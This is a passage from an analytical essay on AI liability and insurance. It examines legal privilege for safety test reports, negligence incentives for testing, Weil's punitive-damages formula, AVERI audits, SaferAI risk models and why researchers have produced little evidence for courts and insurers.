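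Courts decide whether a report is protected from disclosure by considering who hired, directed and paid the expert, who read the report, and whether the company would have needed it anyway for business reasons. In 2015 a court protected a report prepared for lawyers at the retailer Target, which had commissioned a separate investigation for business purposes. A 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One made lawyers less confident that reports would be protected. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases produced a written report before that ruling, and that fewer than 25% did afterward.

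Routine tests before an accident are much harder to protect from disclosure, because a company runs them to improve its product rather than to prepare for a lawsuit. Most of the lawyers interviewed accepted that this was true of security tests, so some focused on softening the results. One described reports full of red warnings as a plaintiff's dream, and had asked a testing firm to leave one particularly bad report as a draft.

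Most interviewees nevertheless thought that the threat of disclosure deterred testing more in theory than in practice, because the benefits of finding weaknesses far outweighed the legal risk. Others worried that it would make testers less candid. The majority's view may not apply to AI. A company with poor cybersecurity is usually the first victim of an attack, so it has a strong reason to test even if nobody can sue. When a chatbot harms a teenager, the developer suffers mainly through lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity, and a damaging test result could make all three worse.

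Recent lawsuits illustrate how technology companies can face legal risk both from testing their products and from stopping the tests. The Raine family's complaint relies on OpenAI's own published scores. In a case brought by US school districts, court filings unsealed in November 2025 allege that Meta abandoned a 2020 study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. The plaintiffs cite both the finding and the decision to end the study. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed.

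Involving lawyers can also backfire. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that privilege did not protect certain advice from Meta's lawyers about limiting or removing research findings on harm to teenagers. The judge applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

### Whether skipping a test is safer than failing one

A company that avoids testing can still lose in court, because failing to test can itself be negligent. *T.J. Hooper* supports this argument, at least where a suitable test was available and cheap. A jury may also hold missing records against the company. One breach lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that a judge would see the absence of a report as a "transparent effort to hide information from plaintiffs". Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they seldom require a company to create evidence.

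How well this argument deters companies from skipping tests depends on how often plaintiffs can win a case over a skipped test. In the earlier example, the coding agent had a 20% chance of a flaw that would cost customers $5 million. The $200,000 evaluation had a 12% chance of finding the flaw and leading to a fix, a 3% chance of finding it without leading to a fix, and a 5% chance of missing a real flaw. Suppose a developer that knew about the flaw and released the agent anyway would owe $15 million, including punitive damages. Under negligence, a developer that tested carefully and missed the flaw would owe nothing.

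| Legal rule | Expected cost with the test | Expected cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and plaintiffs win 90% of cases over a skipped test | $650,000 | $900,000 |
| Negligence, and plaintiffs win 40% of those cases | $650,000 | $400,000 |
| Strict liability | $900,000 | $1 million |

The test benefits society more than it costs, but under a negligence rule the developer will run it only if plaintiffs would win more than 65% of cases over a skipped test. They may well win fewer, because it is hard to prove what a skipped test would have found. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would improve their chances by letting a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself.

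Removing the punitive damages would lower the threshold to 35%, but it would also make it cheaper to find a dangerous flaw and release the agent anyway. Strict liability avoids this trade-off in the example, since the developer pays for the accident whether or not it tested. The developer would still have a reason to avoid keeping records, because victims must prove that the agent caused their loss, and logs may be their only evidence.

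Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping accident investigators' work confidential, whether or not a lawyer hired them, so that companies can get frank written advice. In return, companies would have to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis. After an accident involving a coding agent, the developer might keep the investigators' recommendations private but hand over the logs, the model version, the agent's permissions and earlier test results.

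Trout also wants rules that make incidents harder to hide and, like Schwarcz and Wolff, supports the transparency requirements in California's SB 53. Such rules would work best for tests that the law already requires, because a developer cannot disclose the results of a test it never ran. Lawmakers would also have to keep the list of required evidence up to date, since a list written for today's agents could omit the records that matter most for later ones.

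## Whether technical researchers have built for courts and insurers

Some of the evidence that would matter most in a lawsuit over catastrophic risk does not exist yet. In early 2024, Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* asked technical researchers to produce it by estimating N, the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, and the elasticities, which measure how far precautions against a smaller accident also reduce that harm. Weil offered to talk to anyone interested and perhaps to help them find funding.

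Ammann (2024), in *Post series on "Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI"*, shared the invitation on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where alignment researchers discuss their work. One person commented on the link, wondering whether the idea was "so obviously good it's rarely discussed".

Weil was more specific on AXRP that April, saying that a regulator could use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how much insurance a developer must buy before training or releasing a model, and that insurers could use slightly different tests in underwriting. For punitive damages, Weil again asked for research on N and the elasticities. Filan replied that much of this work would help any effort to govern AI, but that researchers might not have thought about the elasticity question before.

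More than two and a half years later, nobody appears to have published an estimate of N or of either elasticity for a real AI system. The missing elasticities are the more serious problem, because Weil argued in a forum comment that the formula must give them heavy weight, or companies may simply eliminate the warning signs. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a paper from Oxford, concludes that reforms such as expanding punitive damages to cover uninsurable risks would require insurers to develop new actuarial methods.

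The idea of linking safety tests to premiums for catastrophe insurance is older than Weil's post. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) examines whether public model weights could help people obtain pandemic agents, and proposes that developers insure against catastrophes that follow if the weights get out. Outside evaluators would test the model, and more thorough tests would lower the premium by reducing uncertainty. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure, and developers who went without insurance would face severe criminal penalties. The proposal is a single box of short points, so it describes the incentive without designing the tests.

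### Tools for pricing ordinary losses

Researchers have made more progress on everyday commercial harm. Xu and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University, designed a method for insurers to set prices using an agent's logs. They point out that legal and policy writing on AI liability treats the loss model as something outside the contract, meaning that lawyers have proposed rules and insurance schemes on the assumption that somebody else will estimate the losses.

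Chen, who came from a university department of risk management and insurance, proposes a system that puts a price on each action. Chen compares it with five established safety methods, including constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own outputs against written principles, and sandboxing, which restricts the tools an agent may use. None of the five prices actions. Only Chen's system meets all the criteria in the comparison, but Chen chose those criteria. The methods do differ in purpose, however, because safety researchers usually try to make a harmful action less likely or to block it, and they can do either without knowing what it would cost.

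### AVERI's audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-founded it, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards.

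The four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and an assessment of the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

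Brundage and colleagues expect audits to provide evidence in court. A business that deployed an audited model could use the audit to show that it had taken reasonable care before anything went wrong, and a developer with a good audit might persuade a court that someone else, perhaps a user, was to blame. Both uses seem realistic because a court deciding a negligence claim needs to know what a company did, and auditors would have recorded it at the time.

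They also expect audits to give insurers standardized, quantifiable data on risk. This is harder to accept, because an assurance level measures how much to trust an auditor's conclusions, which need not include a failure rate. An auditor could establish beyond doubt that a developer ran every test its policy requires, and the underwriter would still not know how often customers lose data. Audits would help most where the developer already reports a rate and the insurer wants to know whether to trust it. Insurers could also use the proposal that audit findings lapse when their assumptions stop being true, by ending cover under the same conditions.

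AVERI is working on some of the tools. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes BenchRisk, a method for rating the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a developer's private tests and report how good they are without revealing them, which would help an underwriter who suspects that a perfect score came from an easy test. AVERI also wants insurers to consider audits when setting prices. One of its funders is AIUC, whose business combines audits with insurance, although no donor provides most of AVERI's money.

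### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, has come closer to estimating risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each factor. A simulation combines the answers to give a result such as "there is an X% chance that annual damage will exceed $Y".

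This form is very convenient for insurers. Murray and colleagues list three uses: deciding where to spend on defences, choosing which risks to study further, and setting risk thresholds. The list does not include use by courts or insurers.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers found that the best AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them, but they advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for one scenario, and language models posing as experts did so on a larger scale. A lawyer would find it easy to challenge a witness who relied on those figures.

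The models also probably understate the total loss where a few disasters account for much of it, because experts gave a range for the average outcome, not for the full spread of outcomes. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme risks separately.

Even so, the same framework could produce a rough elasticity. When an attack can begin in either of two independent ways, with chances of success *p₁* and *p₂*, the chance that at least one works is

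*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

Suppose a common fraud depends on a phishing message that succeeds 40% of the time. A catastrophic attack on a power grid could start with the same kind of message or with a software flaw that works 50% of the time, so it gets started 70% of the time. A safeguard that halves phishing's success rate halves the fraud, but it lowers the grid attack's chance of starting only from 70% to 60%, a fall of about 14.3%. By Weil's definition, the elasticity is 14.3 ÷ 50, or about 0.29. A jury could conclude that preventing fraud this way does little to prevent the catastrophe.

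Nobody seems to have done this calculation with real estimates. Each expert would need to work part-time for up to a month to assess a single model, a trivial expense compared with a billion-dollar lawsuit. The calculation works better for misuse, where attacks follow familiar steps, than for a system that pursues its own goals.

Other research provides parts of N, the risk that a developer should have recognized on the day it trained or released a particular model. Murray and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows, which is close to Weil's own method. Murray and colleagues also describe Halstead and Righetti's estimates of how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become if AI enabled more science undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza.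 But the framework is a general method and the estimates rely on a hypothetical test result, so N would still have to be calculated for a particular model.

The table adds the evidential ceiling and two gaps from earlier sections. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, devised the ceiling so that AI laboratories would know, before running a test, what they may claim from it.

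| Group | Work | Authors' field | Intended user | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for a court or underwriter | Trout and colleagues: plan for an AI insurance market | Insurance, AI research, law and policy | Insurers and governments | Mainly ordinary |
| | Xu and colleagues: prices from agents' logs | Computer science and engineering | Insurers | Ordinary |
| | Chen: a price for each action | Risk management and insurance | Underwriters and agents' operators | Ordinary |
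| Usable, but made for another purpose | Brundage and colleagues: audits | AI policy, AI research and law | Customers, investors, governments and insurers | Both |
| | Murray and colleagues: cyber risk models | Risk management, AI and cybersecurity | Defenders, evaluators, developers and policymakers | Ordinary to severe |
| | Kaur: the evidential ceiling | Security research | Evaluators and AI laboratories | Both |
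| Needed but missing | Estimates of N and the elasticities | Would need risk modellers and evaluators | Courts awarding punitive damages | Catastrophic |
| | Settled claims involving AI agents | Would come from insurers | Underwriters | Ordinary |
| | Error rates for explanations of a model's behaviour | Would need interpretability researchers | Courts | Both |

The table includes work that researchers designed for underwriters, nearly all of it about ordinary harm, but none that they designed for courts. The closest to technical work for courts is the study by Cen and colleagues of how litigants obtain evidence about AI, which examines barriers to proof but does not offer a test.

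### Who wrote the underwriting report

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which has 37 authors, is the largest collaboration so far between people who test AI and people who might insure it. The corresponding author, Trout, works at AIUC, as do three others. Four work at the insurer QBE, one at the insurer Generali and three at the broker Aon. The technical researchers include Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, Stephen Casper of MIT, Adrien Ecoffet of OpenAI and Matthew Botvinick, who has posts at both Anthropic and Yale Law School. Weil is also an author.

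According to a note on the author list, each person contributed writing, research or review to at least one section. Authors other than Trout do not necessarily endorse every claim, and the authors' employers do not necessarily endorse any. A reader therefore cannot tell whether Ecoffet believes that an evaluation score can support a premium or only helped with a section on another topic. The list is good evidence that insurers can get advice from staff at frontier developers, but weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic would give an insurer its test results.

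The auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues has a similar note, and eleven people worked on both it and the underwriting report, including Weil, Casper, Trout and Brundage. The auditing paper recommends audits to insurers and the underwriting report recommends technical assessment to them, but because of this overlap the two recommendations are closer to one group's opinion than to two independent ones.

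Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They leave larger ones to mutual insurers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and governments. They add that although nobody can insure against extinction, insuring risks correlated with it may help control the risk of extinction. Weil's argument for punitive damages uses the same reasoning, which depends on the same missing estimates.

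### Research agendas and funding calls

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the clearest example of what funders have asked for. It has £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its other backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. AISI reported that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

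UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets researchers two goals: to find ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try, and to find ways to build systems that do not try. Neither goal requires evidence that would persuade a judge or an underwriter, although a project on either might produce some.

The call welcomes economists, but UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks them for incentives and mechanisms that steer AI agents towards good outcomes. The economics of liability is about steering the companies that build those agents. An economist like Shavell would fit the description only by treating the model, rather than the company, as the party to deter.

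The main agendas also borrow from one another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, combines proposals from an earlier International AI Safety Report with priority lists from UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. It sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Assessment could serve courts and insurers, but no category is devoted to them. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a LessWrong post, likewise refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for more ideas. A subject missing from the laboratories' lists could therefore easily be missing from other agendas too, so finding the same omission in several agendas is little more informative than finding it in one.

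Some of the people who write these documents have ties to work on liability and insurance, so a lack of contact probably does not explain the gap. Casper, Ben Bucknall and Patricia Paskov worked on the underwriting report and also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues). The contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include staff of government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, and Alan Chan of the research group GovAI. Chan mentored Weil on the 2023 fellowship that brought Weil into the field, and Trout and colleagues thank Chan in their acknowledgments.

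### Why the gap exists

One possible cause is researchers' training. Filan said on AXRP that people in alignment were mostly AI researchers or young professionals from the effective altruism movement. Weil, an environmental lawyer, was the only lawyer among the 15 to 20 people on that fellowship. The Alignment Project's grants went to fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics. Researchers with these backgrounds may not know that an insurer needs a rate, or that a plaintiff must prove what would have happened otherwise.

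Lack of training is not the main obstacle, because it would hold back work on ordinary losses as much as work on catastrophic ones, and ordinary losses are less neglected. Xu and colleagues built a pricing method without law degrees. Estimating an elasticity also takes statistics and experiments, which technical researchers are good at.

A lack of paying users explains the pattern better. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted cover designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. People tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay, but insurers at least have a potential market.

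Leung and colleagues judge insurability by six criteria, adapted from Berliner's 1982 list. One is that somebody can assess the likelihood and severity of losses, and another is that the largest possible loss has a limit. For catastrophe cover, better research could help with the first but could not reduce the largest loss to an amount an insurer can pay. Trout estimates that insurers could feasibly cover around $20 billion.

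Governments and philanthropists fund plenty of research on catastrophic risk that has no customers. The Alignment Project alone has £27 million. But these funders have asked for work other than evidence for courts and insurers.

Scarce case law may explain why so little of the work is for courts. Tufts Now reported in May 2026 that suits over harms other than copyright were only beginning, and that Anthropic's record copyright settlement had left the legal question open. No court has adopted Weil's formula, so an estimate of N would currently have no use in court. If this explanation is right, technical work for courts should appear first on ordinary harm, as the chatbot cases approach trial.

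Limited access and scarce data are also problems. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. Xu and colleagues had no settled claims to work from, and Murray and colleagues had few recorded harms to check their models against. These shortages make estimates worse, but they don't explain why nobody has tried to make one. Anyone can download an open model, train a copy to avoid one minor kind of deception, and measure whether its more dangerous tendencies also decline. The result might not hold for a frontier model, but it would be the first published elasticity.

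Researchers may also have considered Weil's request and decided it was not worth their time. Some may share Trout's doubts about punitive damages. Others may think N is hopelessly uncertain or that no legislature will pass the scheme. Such decisions are hard to detect because researchers seldom publish their reasons for not pursuing a topic.

On present evidence, weak demand from both courts and insurers best explains the progress on ordinary losses and the lack of work aimed at courts. Researchers' training probably made them slower to start, and poor access limits the quality of their work.

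Several coming changes could test this. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. These auditors should get better access to confidential information, without any new liability. If estimates of catastrophic risk soon follow that a court could use, access mattered more than it now seems. A strict liability law of the kind Weil helped draft for New York and Rhode Island would raise demand for evidence without increasing access to models. The new European product liability rules will be harder to learn from, because they strengthen plaintiffs' claims and their access to evidence at the same time.

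A funder could test the training explanation by offering a few grants for measuring elasticities, with a lawyer available to answer questions. If computer scientists submitted many good proposals, that would suggest they had lacked money and a reason to care rather than ability.

The evidence easiest to obtain may be in the more than 700 unsuccessful applications that UK AISI has on file. If dozens of them proposed work for courts or insurers, the funder's priorities are a large part of the explanation. If none did, the result would be harder to interpret, because applicants tend to propose what a call asks for. Weil could also report how many people replied to the 2024 invitation and what stopped them.
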